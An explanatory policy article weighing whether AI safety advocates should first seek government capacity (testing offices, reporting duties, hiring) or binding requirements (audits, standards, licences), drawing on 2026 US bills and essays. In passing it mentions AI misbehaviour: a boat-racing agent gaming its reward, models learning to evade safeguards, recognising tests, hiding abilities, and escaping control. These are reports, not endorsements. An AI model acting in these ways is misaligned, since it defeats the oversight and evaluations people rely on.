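# Institution-building or binding rules: what AI safety advocates should put first

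## What is the choice between building institutions and writing binding rules?

AI safety advocates are groups and individuals who press governments to reduce the risk of severe harm from advanced artificial intelligence. These harms include biological and chemical weapons, large cyberattacks, and AI systems that escape human control. Advocates focus mostly on frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, though each law defines that group slightly differently. A legislature will grant advocates only a few requests in any year, so they have to decide what to ask for first.

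AI safety advocates could first push for government *capacity*, a standing ability to understand AI and act on it. This requires an office, powers to gather information, and technical staff. Or they could first push for *binding requirements*, which are legal duties governing how developers build, test, secure or release models, with penalties for breach. Policy writers also call these substantive rules.

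Two bills from the US Congress of 2026 show how far apart institution-building and binding rules can be. The House Science Committee's *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026) would write into law a testing centre at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency. Developers would bring in their models by voluntary agreement and would break no law by refusing. The centre could hire up to 15 technical experts outside the ordinary civil-service rules on appointment and pay. It could spend $20 million a year and would close after five years. Its director would have no power to regulate or enforce anything. The bill would also bar federal, state and local governments from using information a company shares with the centre to regulate the activity that information concerns.

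Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act is at the opposite extreme. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes it as a full licensing regime, in which a developer would need the government's approval before releasing an advanced model.

### What capacity consists of

An office helps a government retain what it learns about AI. Its staff can test a model themselves instead of relying on the developer's account or waiting for somebody else's results, and they can carry methods and contacts over from one model to the next. In July 2026 the American and British offices jointly measured the hacking ability of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. One test in NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) measured how often models could turn a software flaw they were given into a working attack.

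The American office is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a unit of NIST that tests frontier models under voluntary agreements with their developers. It was called the US AI Safety Institute until June 2025. Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, also has no direct regulatory powers, but it has almost six times CAISI's funding and more than three times its staff, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises general-purpose models under a binding law, the AI Act. It can decide on its own to place a smaller model in the Act's most heavily regulated class, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a study of frontier AI laws by the think tank CSIS.

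Creating a government office does not in itself give it the power to demand information. Without that power, the government depends on what companies volunteer. *Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock 2026), an essay on preparing governments to regulate AI before they commit to particular rules, distinguishes reporting requirements, which oblige a company to give information to a government office, from transparency requirements, which oblige it to publish. Reports can go into more detail, because trade secrets and security-sensitive findings stay out of public view. Publication lets academics, civil society groups and independent researchers add their work to the government's. Under President Biden, the Commerce Department proposed a reporting rule that would have covered the results of internal safety tests and the protection of model weights, the numerical parameters that make up a trained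 model. Winter and Bullock estimate that compliance would have meant roughly five companies each sending one email every few months. The department abandoned the proposal after President Trump revoked the executive order behind it. The essay also recommends legal protection for whistleblowers, which would help officials learn facts that a company would rather keep to itself.

Winter and Bullock rank hiring above every other part of capacity, and note that private pay can exceed government salaries by orders of magnitude. *Position* (2024), a paper on technical talent in government, describes how technical specialists help set priorities, turn them into workable policies, and enforce the result. A government needs such specialists to judge whether a company's safety test measured anything useful. The paper also warns that binding rules such as mandatory registration or approval before sale,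 if officials design them badly, may fail to make products safe and still burden research.

### From capacity to rule

Most of what advocates ask for falls between a funded testing centre and a licence. State legislatures have already passed some of these measures. According to CSIS, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both require developers to publish a safety framework, which describes the severe risks of a company's models and what the company will do about them, while Illinois's SB 315 also requires outside audits. Advocates are still asking for other measures. In a September 2026 letter to Senate leaders, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and more than a dozen other organizations asked that the government, not the companies, set "mandatory, binding, and enforceable safety standards".

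| Ask | What a developer must do | What the government gains | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Funding an institute | Nothing | Staff and tools for testing | AI Security and Innovation Act |
| Reporting duty | Send information to an office | Facts that companies keep private | Biden-era Commerce Department proposal |
| Duty to publish a safety framework | Write and publish its plan for severe risks | A public text to compare with conduct | California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act |
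| Mandatory audits | Let an outside auditor in | A check on the company's own account | Illinois's SB 315 |
| Government-set safety standards | Meet a standard it did not write | Control over what counts as safe enough | September 2026 letter to the Senate |
| Licence before release | Obtain approval for the model | Power to stop a release | MONITOR Act |

The ordering is rough, and audits are the hardest item to place. An auditor who checks only whether a company follows its own plan leaves the plan's content to the company, while one who judges whether the plan is adequate comes close to setting a standard. Winter and Bullock want auditors to do both, as the next step after reporting and transparency duties. The EU AI Act fits in several rows. It requires developers of the largest models to evaluate them, assess and reduce risks, report incidents and maintain cybersecurity, but its wording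 is so broad that a voluntary code of practice supplies the detail.

The lower rows also require capacity, because somebody has to write the standard and read the licence applications. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) says that a proposed pre-release assessment "binds in proportion to CAISI's capacity". The requirement has little force until the office has the staff and tools to keep pace with every frontier release. An understaffed licensing office would have to delay releases or approve them without proper review.

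Reporting and transparency duties are the most likely to cause confusion because they are binding in form. A company that ignores one breaks the law, but it can usually comply without changing how it trains, tests or releases a model. Winter and Bullock observe that the state transparency laws mostly require documents much like those frontier developers were already writing voluntarily. These duties change how much officials and outsiders know. Bullock (2026), a shorter version of the same argument, counts information-gathering powers among the "foundational building blocks for future governance efforts". The groups behind the ARI letter want far stricter law, but they also distinguish transparency from the rules they want. They think transparency will keep falling short without binding federal standards beside it.

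Requiring developers to publish safety frameworks puts some pressure on their conduct. According to CSIS, these laws commonly require developers to implement a framework as well as publish one, so a developer may have to follow what it wrote. But the developer still decides what the framework says. An advocate who wins a transparency law therefore mainly gains knowledge, which makes the law closer to building capacity than its penalty clause would suggest.

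### How an American agency comes to exist, and what preemption is

The executive branch can set up a US government body inside an existing department, or Congress can create one by statute. The executive branch created CAISI. It began in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute, and its name and mission statement changed under the next administration, according to MeriTalk. On 29 September 2026, President Trump signed an order that replaced the term "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" across the executive branch, as the Commerce Department announced. The office now appears on its web page as NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, though most writing about it predates that change and uses the name CAISI. Congress did not vote on the office's creation or on any of these changes. To *codify* such a body is to establish it in statute,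 after which a president needs a new law to abolish it.

Congress authorizes an agency and funds it in separate laws, as the Congressional Research Service's *Authorizations and the Appropriations Process* describes. The *authorization* gives the agency its authority to act and often names a sum, but the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Budget Process* explains that this sum only guides the committees that write the spending bills. The agency can't spend anything until an *appropriation* provides the money, normally one year at a time. The AI Security and Innovation Act would authorize $20 million a year, but Congress could pass the bill and then appropriate half as much. Congress also funds bodies that no statute establishes, such as CAISI. Transformer reports that CAISI had roughly $15 million in 2026, with $10 million from appropriations and the rest from a government technology loan.

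*Preemption* occurs when federal law displaces state law. It matters to this choice because much of the law that already binds frontier developers in the United States is state law, such as California's and New York's, so a federal bill can remove rules as well as add them. According to Winter and Bullock, Congress has usually displaced state law on a new technology only after settling on a federal approach. A 2025 proposal would instead have stopped states from enforcing nearly all of their AI laws for ten years, with no federal rules to replace them. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to strike it.

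### When the two priorities compete

Political capital is the limited attention, goodwill and bargaining power that advocates can spend on lawmakers. Time on the floor, where the full House or Senate votes, is probably the scarcest part of it. By Winter and Bullock's count, only 27 bills became law in 2023. In mid-September 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that none of the eleven had reached the House floor. *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* (Stanciuc, 2026) described three AI bills in the Senate, none with a timetable for a vote. A group that persuades the leadership to schedule one AI bill may well be unable to get a vote on another.

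Provisions inside a single bill compete too, because lawmakers trade them. The Great American AI Act, a 2026 House draft, would authorize $100 million for CAISI and require frontier developers to retain an independent verification organization, a private auditor licensed by the government. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, the draft would also preempt, for three years, state laws that specifically regulate AI model development. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the draft the best federal framework for frontier AI safety yet proposed, but judged it worse than nothing as written because its preemption was so broad. Someone who cares most about a well-funded CAISI might accept that trade, but not someone who cares most about keeping the state rules.

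Staff time is also a constraint. At a small organization, the same few people read each draft, propose wording, brief congressional aides and seek support from other groups for every bill. If they spend a week on an agency's hiring rules, they have one less week to work on the penalty clause in a standards bill.

Some requests barely compete with each other, though. Congress takes up spending bills every year whether or not it legislates on AI, so a funding request such as the *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026) doesn't need its own floor time. A campaign for audits in a state capital targets different lawmakers from a campaign for CAISI in Washington, even if the same advocates run both. Political capital can also grow suddenly. Bullock told Transformer that a scare, or an accident in which people got hurt, might produce a rush of interest in a stronger CAISI, and such a rush could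 help rules pass too. A single bill can also combine institution-building and binding rules, as all three of the serious frontier AI bills that Hashim and colleagues counted in December 2026 do.

Winter and Bullock think the conflict is even smaller. They urge people who favour strict regulation to support capacity measures now, "even as you continue to advocate for more ambitious proposals". This advice is easy to follow when support means signing a letter, but harder when the sponsor of a capacity bill wants help finding votes, or when a senator who has just voted to fund an institute sees no need to do more on AI that year.

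## Why would advocates build government capacity first?

Winter and Bullock advise supporting capacity measures now because of an argument about timing that they call *radical optionality*. They argue that governments should avoid overregulating AI in the short term and use the time to build institutions, information channels and legal powers, so that they can regulate competently later if they need to. A capable office is a little like a financial option, which gives its holder the right, but not the duty, to act later.

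Winter and Bullock start from four assumptions:

1. There is a real possibility of *transformative AI* within ten years, meaning AI that brings about a change at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution.
2. Nobody can say with confidence what such systems will be able to do, what good and harm will come of them, or how society should respond.
3. A technology of that importance, with military as well as civilian uses, will inevitably need some government oversight.
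4. The institutions that could provide the oversight take years to build, so governments can't wait until the systems exist.

If nobody knows what these systems will be like, a detailed rule written today may well address the wrong thing. But if oversight is coming anyway, somebody will have to write rules, perhaps in a hurry. The office that gathers information for those rules therefore has to be set up before they are written. Winter and Bullock don't defend the claim about ten years. In the shorter version, Bullock assumes less, only "some possibility" of transformative AI within the next 15 years or so.

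Advocates would build government capacity first mainly because it takes a long time. A government has to find scarce experts, set up secure ways to test models and share the results, and draft powers that are flexible and lawful. People also tend to misjudge fast growth. Winter and Bullock recall that epidemiologists in early 2020 dismissed COVID-19 as less prevalent than flu, and that the International Energy Agency spent over a decade predicting that solar power would level off while it grew by roughly 25 percent a year. A government that waits for unmistakable evidence of danger would start hiring when it should already be acting. Starting early also gives officials practice in handling companies' secrets before those secrets become critical.

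The same reasoning can count against building capacity first if AI moves fast enough, because an office that needs four years to become competent is little use against a danger that arrives in two. Watney, who heads public policy at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, reports in *A Long Sequence of Small, Correct Decisions* that researchers at AI companies see a realistic chance that AI systems will start improving themselves in a loop within 12 to 24 months. Watney wants new institutions built much faster. One idea is to start technical bodies outside government, where they can grow faster, and attach them to the bureaucracy later. That would help with staff and methods, but a private body can't compel a company to hand anything over.

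### What Winter and Bullock would build

Winter and Bullock want federal protection for whistleblowers, in addition to the reporting duties, audits and hiring reforms they consider central to capacity. California's SB 53 protects only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address catastrophic risks. Other California law protects people who report a violation of law, but a dangerous release may not break any law. Winter and Bullock give the example of Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that found thousands of previously unknown software flaws. A company that released a similar model without warning would probably not have broken the law. Senator Chuck Grassley's AI Whistleblower Protection Act would protect an employee who told a government agency about a "substantial and specific" danger of that kind.

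They also want the government to write detailed standards for physical and computer security at AI companies. If a foreign state steals a model's weights, the government loses the option of controlling how people use that model, which the rest of the programme preserves. The standards would be voluntary, but the government could make them a condition of federal grants and contracts, as the Defense Department already does with its cybersecurity certification programme. The government would also clarify that AI companies can share certain safety information with each other without breaching antitrust law, and would exchange test results with allies.

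Some advocates recommend hiring more experts than current work requires. A government could keep a reserve corps of private-sector specialists to call on in an emergency, and Congress could amend the law on temporary staff exchanges so that agencies can borrow people from companies. Watney similarly proposes fast security clearances and having engineers move from the frontier companies into public service and back. Watney also proposes stronger technical support for Congress, independent auditors, and an accident investigator modelled on the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates plane crashes in the United States.

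The word "radical" refers to how much governments should spend on preserving their options. The published wording, which Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark quotes in the newsletter Import AI, calls for "an extraordinary amount of money, effort, and political capital." Winter and Bullock reason that the money is well spent if a measure has even a 5 percent chance of helping the world through a change on the scale of the Industrial Revolution. They regard harm to innovation as the only serious downside.

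Many safety advocates will disagree with Winter and Bullock about that last step. The 5 percent reasoning would justify a binding safety standard just as well as an office, unless the standard slows innovation and the slowdown does real harm. Winter and Bullock think both would happen, partly because new technologies have usually benefited society in the long run and partly because research would continue in authoritarian states. An advocate who regards slower AI development as a benefit has no reason to accept their distinction between standards and offices. Advocacy groups also can't use their influence as freely as governments can spend money, because a group that uses up its influence on a hiring bill can't borrow more for an audit bill.

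Winter and Bullock's argument to people who want stricter law is about feasibility. State transparency laws have passed, whereas an international treaty against frontier AI development or a moratorium on building data centres has no realistic chance of becoming law soon. Bullock adds that someone who favours restrictive regulation should find radical optionality insufficient but still better than the status quo. This is probably true, but it doesn't tell advocates whether an office is better than whatever else they could have won. Comparing an office with mandatory audits, which Winter and Bullock also want, would be a harder test than comparing it with a treaty.

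### How rules miss their targets

The main reason to delay detailed rules is that lawmakers have often aimed them badly. *The Governance Misspecification Problem*, an article from the Institute for Law & AI, where Winter and Bullock both work, borrows the term "misspecification" from AI research. Engineers *misspecify* a system's goal when they reward something easy to measure instead of what they want. OpenAI researchers once trained a program to play a boat-racing game and rewarded it for points. The boat drove in circles collecting bonuses and never finished the race. Lawmakers do something similar when they write a rule around a *proxy*, a measurable stand-in for what concerns them, and the proxy then stops matching that concern.

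The article's clearest case is the Audio Home Recording Act of 1992. Record companies and makers of recording equipment had argued for years over whether people could legally copy music at home. Congress settled the dispute by allowing home copies and adding a royalty to the price of equipment that made digital ones. It assumed that digital audio tape recorders would soon be common in homes and wrote a long, detailed law around them. The law's definition of a "digital musical recording" excluded anything stored on an object that also held computer programs, so it left out music on hard drives.

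The tape recorders never caught on. Less than six years after the Act passed, the record industry's trade association sued the maker of the Rio, an early MP3 player. A federal appeals court held that the Act didn't apply, because the Rio copied music only from a computer's hard drive. The judges acknowledged that their reading would "effectively eviscerate the Act", since any manufacturer could avoid the royalty by passing music through a computer first.

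A proxy can also cover too much. Nevada's 2011 law on driverless cars defined them so loosely that it included ordinary new cars with automatic collision avoidance. It would have effectively banned most new models if the legislature had not repealed and replaced it. The recording law, by contrast, did little about the machines people went on to buy.

Both mistakes are easy to make with AI. Watney gives an example from AI safety. Two or three years ago, the consensus was that developers should include alignment research in a model's training data so that the model would understand what people wanted from it. The emerging view is now the opposite, because the research can teach a model to evade the safeguards it describes. If a law had required the earlier practice, it would now require something many specialists think is harmful.

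The historical record supports this argument only weakly, however. The article selects laws that failed and doesn't compare them in detail with rules on other subjects, so it can't show how often such laws fail. One of its cases is also evidence against the idea that an expert office would do much better. In the 1990s the US government restricted exports of supercomputers, which it defined by how many millions of operations they could perform each second. Officials could update this threshold and did so repeatedly, raising it from 195 in 1991 to 85,000 in 2000. By the late 1990s buyers could link cheap machines into clusters that outperformed most supercomputers, so the measure no longer worked, but the government kept it until 2006. By the article's estimate, the controls were badly misspecified for nearly seven years, even with an attentive agency in charge.

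Officials moved faster in 2023. After the Commerce Department restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China, Nvidia redesigned its chips to fit under the limits and kept selling. The department announced a rule against the redesigned chips about a year after the original restrictions, and waived the usual 30-day wait before it took effect. A year is much better than seven, but it is still a long time by the standards of AI development, and Commerce already had a legal power it could use.

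### SB 1047 and the cost of DeepSeek's model

Winter and Bullock apply the argument to SB 1047, the California safety bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. The bill covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, one of the best models of its time at step-by-step reasoning. DeepSeek had apparently spent less than $6 million on the final training run of R1's base model. Winter and Bullock conclude that the threshold would have been more or less obsolete within months, and that California would have needed a new bill to change it.

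The $6 million figure was not the full cost of R1. It covers one final run and leaves out salaries, chip purchases, earlier experiments, failed attempts and the further training that turned the base model into R1. The comparison would be very unfair if SB 1047 had counted all of those costs.

The bill didn't count most of it. According to the copy in ETO AGORA's online archive of AI laws, *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)*, the $100 million threshold applied to the cost of the computing power used to train the model, at average market rental rates. Salaries and research budgets didn't count. A developer might have had to include the later training for R1, but the law would have covered the model only if that training cost more than $94 million. The comparison is therefore fairer on the cost threshold than it first appears.

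Lowering SB 1047's cost threshold alone would probably not have brought DeepSeek's $6 million model under the bill. The *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary* shows that the bill covered a newly trained model only if training cost at least $100 million *and* used more than 10^26 computing operations. If the drafters paired those numbers because $100 million bought roughly 10^26 operations at the time, then $6 million bought about 6 × 10^24, a seventeenth of the computing threshold. This is a rough inference from the bill's figures, but it suggests that DeepSeek's model would have fallen below both thresholds.

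A state agency could have adjusted the computing threshold, but only from 2027, two years after R1 appeared, and it could never have changed the money threshold. The legal blog Inside Global Tech notes that the bill tied the money threshold to inflation, so it would have risen while training became cheaper. *The Governance Misspecification Problem* reports that the cost of training a basic image classifier to 93 percent accuracy on a standard test fell from $1,000 in 2017 to $5 in 2021.

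SB 1047 would still have covered any model above both thresholds, so "obsolete" goes too far. DeepSeek showed only that a very capable model could come in below them. Ignorance of the technology also doesn't fully explain the flaw. Earlier drafts had a definition that officials could update more easily and no cost threshold, which Winter and Bullock think was probably added to reassure startups. A year later, according to a California Assembly analysis, changes to SB 53 narrowed that bill to meet opponents' concerns, and one of them removed the Attorney General's power to make adjustments by regulation. A better-informed office could have warned the legislature about a rigid threshold, but it couldn't have removed the political pressure for one.

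How much a bad threshold matters depends on what happens to a company that crosses it. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) distinguishes limits on what developers may do with AI from process regulation, which governs how they go about it and includes duties to register a model, assess its risks or report incidents. If a registration threshold is in the wrong place, some companies do unnecessary paperwork. An error is far more serious if the threshold decides whether a company may release a product. Casper and his co-authors accept that limited knowledge can be a reason to postpone limits on what developers do. They conclude the opposite for process regulation, because governments need those duties in order to learn. Winter and Bullock would agree about most of these duties. The misspecification argument is therefore strong against a detailed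 licensing standard but very weak against a duty to report.

### A worked example with invented numbers

The numbers below are invented. They show how the parts of the argument fit together and are not estimates.

Suppose that a well-aimed rule is worth 100 points and a badly aimed one 20. Suppose also that lawmakers have a 40% chance of aiming a rule well if they write it today, and an 80% chance if they write it later with advice from an informed office. The expected value is then 0.4 × 100 + 0.6 × 20 = 52 for a rule written today and 0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 20 = 84 for one written later.

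Waiting looks better so far, but the later rule may never pass. The office has to survive, which happens with probability *s*, and lawmakers then have to act in time, which happens with probability *a*. If either fails, advocates get nothing, so waiting is worth *s* × *a* × 84. This beats the 52 from a rule today only if *s* × *a* is above 52/84, or about 0.62. If each probability is 70 percent, the product is 0.49 and the rule today is the better choice.

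Advocates also have to get their proposal through the legislature. Suppose a campaign for the rule succeeds with probability 0.2 and a campaign for the office with probability 0.5. The rule campaign is then worth 0.2 × 52 = 10.4, and the office campaign is worth 0.5 × 84 × *s* × *a* = 42 × *s* × *a*. The threshold for *s* × *a* drops to 10.4/42, or about 0.25, and 0.49 is now well above it. The office wins only because it is easier to pass, so the case for building capacity first depends heavily on whether that is true.

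Other changes move the bar as well. Each row of the table changes one thing from the first row.

| Assumption | Value of a rule now | Value of a later rule, if it comes | *s* × *a* must exceed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting numbers | 52 | 84 | 0.62 |
| Rule passes with probability 0.2, office with 0.5 | 10.4 | 42 | 0.25 |
| A badly aimed rule does harm (worth −40) | 16 | 72 | 0.22 |
| A badly aimed rule is still fairly useful (worth 60) | 76 | 92 | 0.83 |
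| The office improves the odds of a good rule only to 0.6 | 52 | 68 | 0.76 |
| Without an office, the early rule has half its effect | 26 | 84 | 0.31 |
| One chance in five that disaster strikes first and makes the later rule worthless | 52 | 67.2 | 0.77 |

People who disagree about which should come first may be disagreeing about the third and fourth rows. Someone who expects bad regulation to resemble Nevada's car law before its repeal will want to wait on binding rules. But if the typical failure is a safety duty that covers some companies unnecessarily and misses a few it should cover, the duty still provides most of its benefit, and waiting is hard to justify.

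The last two rows cover enforcement and irreversible harm, which the basic model leaves out. In the podcast discussion *Scaling Laws, Radical Optionality*, Rozenshtein, Winter and Bullock (2026) considered the risk that Europe's precautionary approach will produce regulation without the expertise to enforce it. That risk supports the case for an office. Irreversible harm supports the case for an earlier rule. The model treats a later rule as a complete substitute for an earlier one, but no later rule can undo a pandemic that someone uses an AI system to start in the meantime.

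The model also leaves out the possibility that advocates might win both the rule and the office, and that the office could correct the rule later. Having both is worth 52 without a correction and 84 with one, so the expected value is 52 + 32 × *s* × *a*, which is never worse than either measure alone. Winter and Bullock's case for holding back on rules must then rest on the claim that advocates can't get both, or that an early rule is hard to correct. They do say that regulatory regimes are "stickier" than people expect, but their examples are mixed. Nevada fixed its law promptly, while Congress left the definitions in the recording act to fail. A federal AI statute would probably be more like the recording act, because Congress passes so few bills.

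The model's least certain number may be *a*, the chance that lawmakers act in time. Winter and Bullock leave the decision of when to act to "the appropriate authorities". They also mention *if-then commitments*, rules that take effect only when a specified event occurs, such as a model showing a particular dangerous ability. Passing one would raise *a* because the legislature would have decided in advance. But the commitment would also be a binding rule written early, and lawmakers could misspecify its trigger.

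Watney is more hopeful about *a*, because policy tends to change in bursts. Congress created NASA within a year of the Soviet Sputnik launch, and most of America's biosecurity system was created shortly after the anthrax attacks of 2001. A major cyberattack or clear evidence of a model working against its developer could open a similar window for AI policy. Lawmakers will then use whatever is ready, so Watney wants to have trained people and finished legislative text in place beforehand. Without them, Watney expects panic, symbolic laws and rules written by industry. This is a good reason to prepare, but building an office is not the only way to do so. A group that had spent years refining an audit bill would also be ready. And if it takes a disaster to open the window, the new policy will come too late for the people harmed.

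### Objections to a more capable government

Some critics fear that officials with new powers will find reasons to use them. Winter and Bullock reply that elected politicians should supervise the agencies, and that their proposals mostly concern information, staff and security, which are hard to abuse. This is fair for testing and hiring. But they also want agencies to have flexible authority and to decide which models count as "frontier", and deciding whom a law covers is a considerable power. Clark agrees with all of their recommendations but doubts this reply, warning in Import AI that a motivated government can make an authority far more forceful than its drafters intended. Many safety advocates would welcome a government that is readier to act, but they also need votes from lawmakers who would not welcome it.

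Flexibility also gives voters less say. Agencies can move faster if they skip the usual public comment period, and they can update a definition more quickly than Congress can. The Supreme Court has also been narrowing the powers that Congress may delegate to agencies. Winter and Bullock acknowledge this trade-off but argue that an unprepared government would be worse for democracy. They have in mind former OpenAI employee Leopold Aschenbrenner's prediction that the US government will suddenly take over AI development in a secret crash programme like the one that built the atomic bomb. An informed government would have other choices in such a crisis, but it might also find a takeover easier to carry out, and Winter and Bullock offer no way to tell which effect would be larger.

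Winter and Bullock answer the fear of government abuse more convincingly, because it changed what they propose. They leave out the stronger emergency powers for the executive that AI governance researchers long favoured, and cite the Defense Department's dispute with Anthropic as one reason. In their account, written in April 2026, the government appeared to be using powers meant for foreign adversaries and wartime to punish an American company for its position in a contract negotiation. They suggest that officials should use only AI systems that refuse illegal orders. They also think that being good at safety testing does little to help a government oppress people. This seems right for most tests, but less so for tests of hacking ability, because a security agency would learn from the results which model to ask for.

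Others would leave most of the work to private regulators. The policy writer Dean Ball has proposed such a system for supervising AI companies, and so, separately, have Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark. Winter and Bullock point out that both plans need a highly competent government office to license the private regulators and withdraw licences from bad ones. Even these plans therefore require some government capacity, but that doesn't establish how large the office should be. Choosing good regulators may take fewer experts than testing every frontier model.

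Winter and Bullock add that an industry group can't force companies to follow its standards, and that with billions of dollars at stake, trusting every company to comply voluntarily is "a recipe for disaster". Advocates of binding rules could make the same argument, and Winter and Bullock differ from them mainly in thinking that compulsion can come later.

### Whether the position suits industry

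A company that wanted to avoid regulation for as long as possible might well support better-funded government research. The Future of Life Institute's *How to Govern AI When You Can't Predict the Future*, a podcast interview with Bullock, has a chapter titled "Industry convenience concerns". Casper and his co-authors developed the general suspicion more than a year before the essay appeared, in a criticism of calls for "evidence-based AI policy", under which governments would have to meet a high standard of proof before regulating. Tobacco and fossil fuel companies used the same language for decades to delay laws. Casper and his co-authors also found that five of the seventeen people who signed one prominent article calling for such a policy had industry ties that the article didn't disclose.

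Winter and Bullock acknowledge that AI companies support building government capacity. They say no company objected to the basic idea of the Biden-era reporting rule. OpenAI and Anthropic have both proposed a larger role for CAISI. Bullock expects capacity to benefit AI companies, which would rather face a competent regulator than a panicked one if the public ever demands action. Industry support makes a bill easier to pass, and it also suggests that the companies don't expect the bill to cost them much.

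The comparison with tobacco is weaker where disclosure is compulsory. Cigarette companies asked for more evidence while hiding what they had. A reporting duty takes away the choice to hide evidence, and whistleblower protections make concealment riskier. Casper and colleagues recommend both measures, and "AI governance institutes" come first on their list of 15 ways for governments to gather evidence. The comparison fits a voluntary testing centre much better, because a company can praise the centre in public, decline to share an embarrassing result, and tell lawmakers that the science is still unsettled.

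In 2024, Transformer proposed separating the two motives by asking people who want evidence before regulation to name what evidence would be enough and what action should follow. An advocacy group can ask the same of any senator or company that offers to support an institute now and consider rules later.

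## Why would advocates seek binding requirements first?

Advocates who want binding requirements first think governments already have enough evidence to act. Jason Green-Lowe, who ran the Center for AI Policy, a small lobbying group in Washington, argued in 2025 that governing AI is mainly a problem of incentives. A company that releases a risky model keeps most of the profit and prestige, but if the model helps somebody start an epidemic, people everywhere suffer. In Green-Lowe's view, everyone involved already understands this, so more research on it won't change what companies do.

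Green-Lowe contrasts governance with technical research on making AI safe. Engineers tend to adopt a good safety technique once somebody discovers it, because they want their systems to follow instructions. Companies have no such reason to adopt a policy that takes decisions out of their hands.

### An office that cannot compel anyone

If incentives are the problem, a testing office with no power over developers does not solve it. The office may find that a model is dangerous, but the company can still release it. Green-Lowe criticized President Biden's executive order because a company could have reported alarming test results to the government and then released the model anyway. The groups behind the ARI letter likewise object that voluntary transparency reaches "only as far as tech companies will allow".

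At a minimum, Green-Lowe wants the chief executive of a company that has spent a billion dollars on a model to have to get a second opinion before releasing it, from somebody with a reason to be careful, such as an auditor, an insurer or a regulator. Lawsuits aren't a reliable substitute. Customers have to pay to use ChatGPT, but bystanders harmed by it would have to sue for compensation, and most people in that position never sue or recover only a fraction of their loss.

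The best reply is that information changes incentives too. A company that must send officials its test results has a reason to fix a dangerous model first, especially if the results could later come up in a lawsuit or a congressional hearing. This is a good argument for reporting duties but a much weaker one for a voluntary testing centre.

A weak office might also help in ways that have little to do with incentives. Michael Dickens, a writer on AI risk, wants an international ban on superintelligent AI, meaning AI far more capable than people, until somebody can prove it safe. Dickens nevertheless sees three ways that a standards body could reduce the risk:

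- It could publish the best current safety practices, so that companies can adopt them more easily.
- It could settle which office will supervise developers if lawmakers later require supervision.
- It could work out which strict rules would be useful, so that lawmakers aim them better.

The last two are close to Winter and Bullock's case for capacity, although Dickens would prefer strict rules. Dickens also assessed other weak measures:

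| Measure | How it could reduce risk | Dickens's assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Tests for dangerous abilities | Officials learn what models can do, and a later law could order a shutdown on the basis of the results | One of the better options, but models increasingly recognise when they are being tested |
| Duty to publish a safety framework | Every developer has to have a plan, and outsiders can press for a better one | A minor gain, because most frontier developers already publish one |
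| Advance notice of large training runs | Officials know who is training what | Unclear what this achieves unless the government also limits training |
| Whistleblower protection | Employees expose dangerous conduct, and support for strict rules grows | Clearly worth having, but the effect is probably small |
| Incident reports | Officials learn about alarming failures | Less promising than tests, because a failure has to happen and somebody has to notice it in time |
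| Security against model theft | Rivals can't catch up by stealing a model, so developers feel less pressure to rush | Very good if feasible, but requirements that worked would hardly be weak |

Dickens would pass any of these measures but ranks strict regulation well above them, because weak rules are unlikely to prevent a catastrophe on their own and there may not be much time. Dickens is tentative about this ranking and doesn't estimate how much any measure would help. Dickens also thinks endorsing a weak bill takes much less effort than campaigning for it. A group that issued a statement supporting California's SB 53 gave up almost nothing, because no stricter bill was competing with it.

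### Whether more study would help

Green-Lowe argues that the best-known policies are already worth their cost. The Center for AI Policy estimated that its own strict proposals would cost the government about $60 million a year and the industry about $1 billion, less than 1 percent of the industry's revenue in 2025. Green-Lowe then values a human life at $1 million and supposes that regulation has a 0.1 percent chance of preventing a billion deaths:

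0.001 × 1,000,000,000 × $1,000,000 = $1 trillion

That is more than 900 times the annual cost. Even if the chance were a hundred times smaller, the benefit would still be $10 billion, about nine times the cost.

The 0.1 percent is an assumption, though, and the calculation leaves out any chance that the rules make a catastrophe more likely. If that chance were similar, the expected benefit would disappear. Like Winter and Bullock's 5 percent, the figure would justify an office just as well as binding rules.

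Green-Lowe has a better answer to the worry that rules will go out of date, which is that a law still protects people until then. Waiting makes sense only if later drafters will have an easier task, or if the old law would soon do more harm than good. AI is likely to change faster in future, so later drafters will probably have a harder task. The Center for AI Policy's model bill also included an Office of Standards to keep its technical thresholds current. Even this strict proposal would have built institutional capacity, but without delaying the legal duties until the office was ready.

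The claim that more study won't help is convincing on whether to regulate at all, but less so on what a standard should require. An auditor who knows that companies have bad incentives still may not know which test would expose a model that hides its abilities, and a law that requires the wrong test could do real damage.

### When safety law works against safety

*Ways I Expect AI Regulation To Increase Extinction Risk*, a set of short stories from 2023, illustrates how this damage might happen. In one story, Alice works on the safety team of an AI company and suspects that a new model has dangerous abilities. The regulator, however, is holding up the release because the model is slightly worse than its predecessor at recognising people with facial tattoos or piercings. Alice's manager orders her to work only on that problem, because the safety team's job is to get models through the regulator's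 checks. Congress passed the rules before anyone invented the technique that worries Alice, and nobody has started to update them.

The stories are deliberately exaggerated and are not evidence that this will happen. But companies have few safety specialists, and legally required work will usually come before other work. The author compares such rules to the ethics boards that must approve research on human subjects. The concern is serious if a law prescribes detailed tests, but weaker if it makes a company hire an auditor and leaves the choice of tests open.

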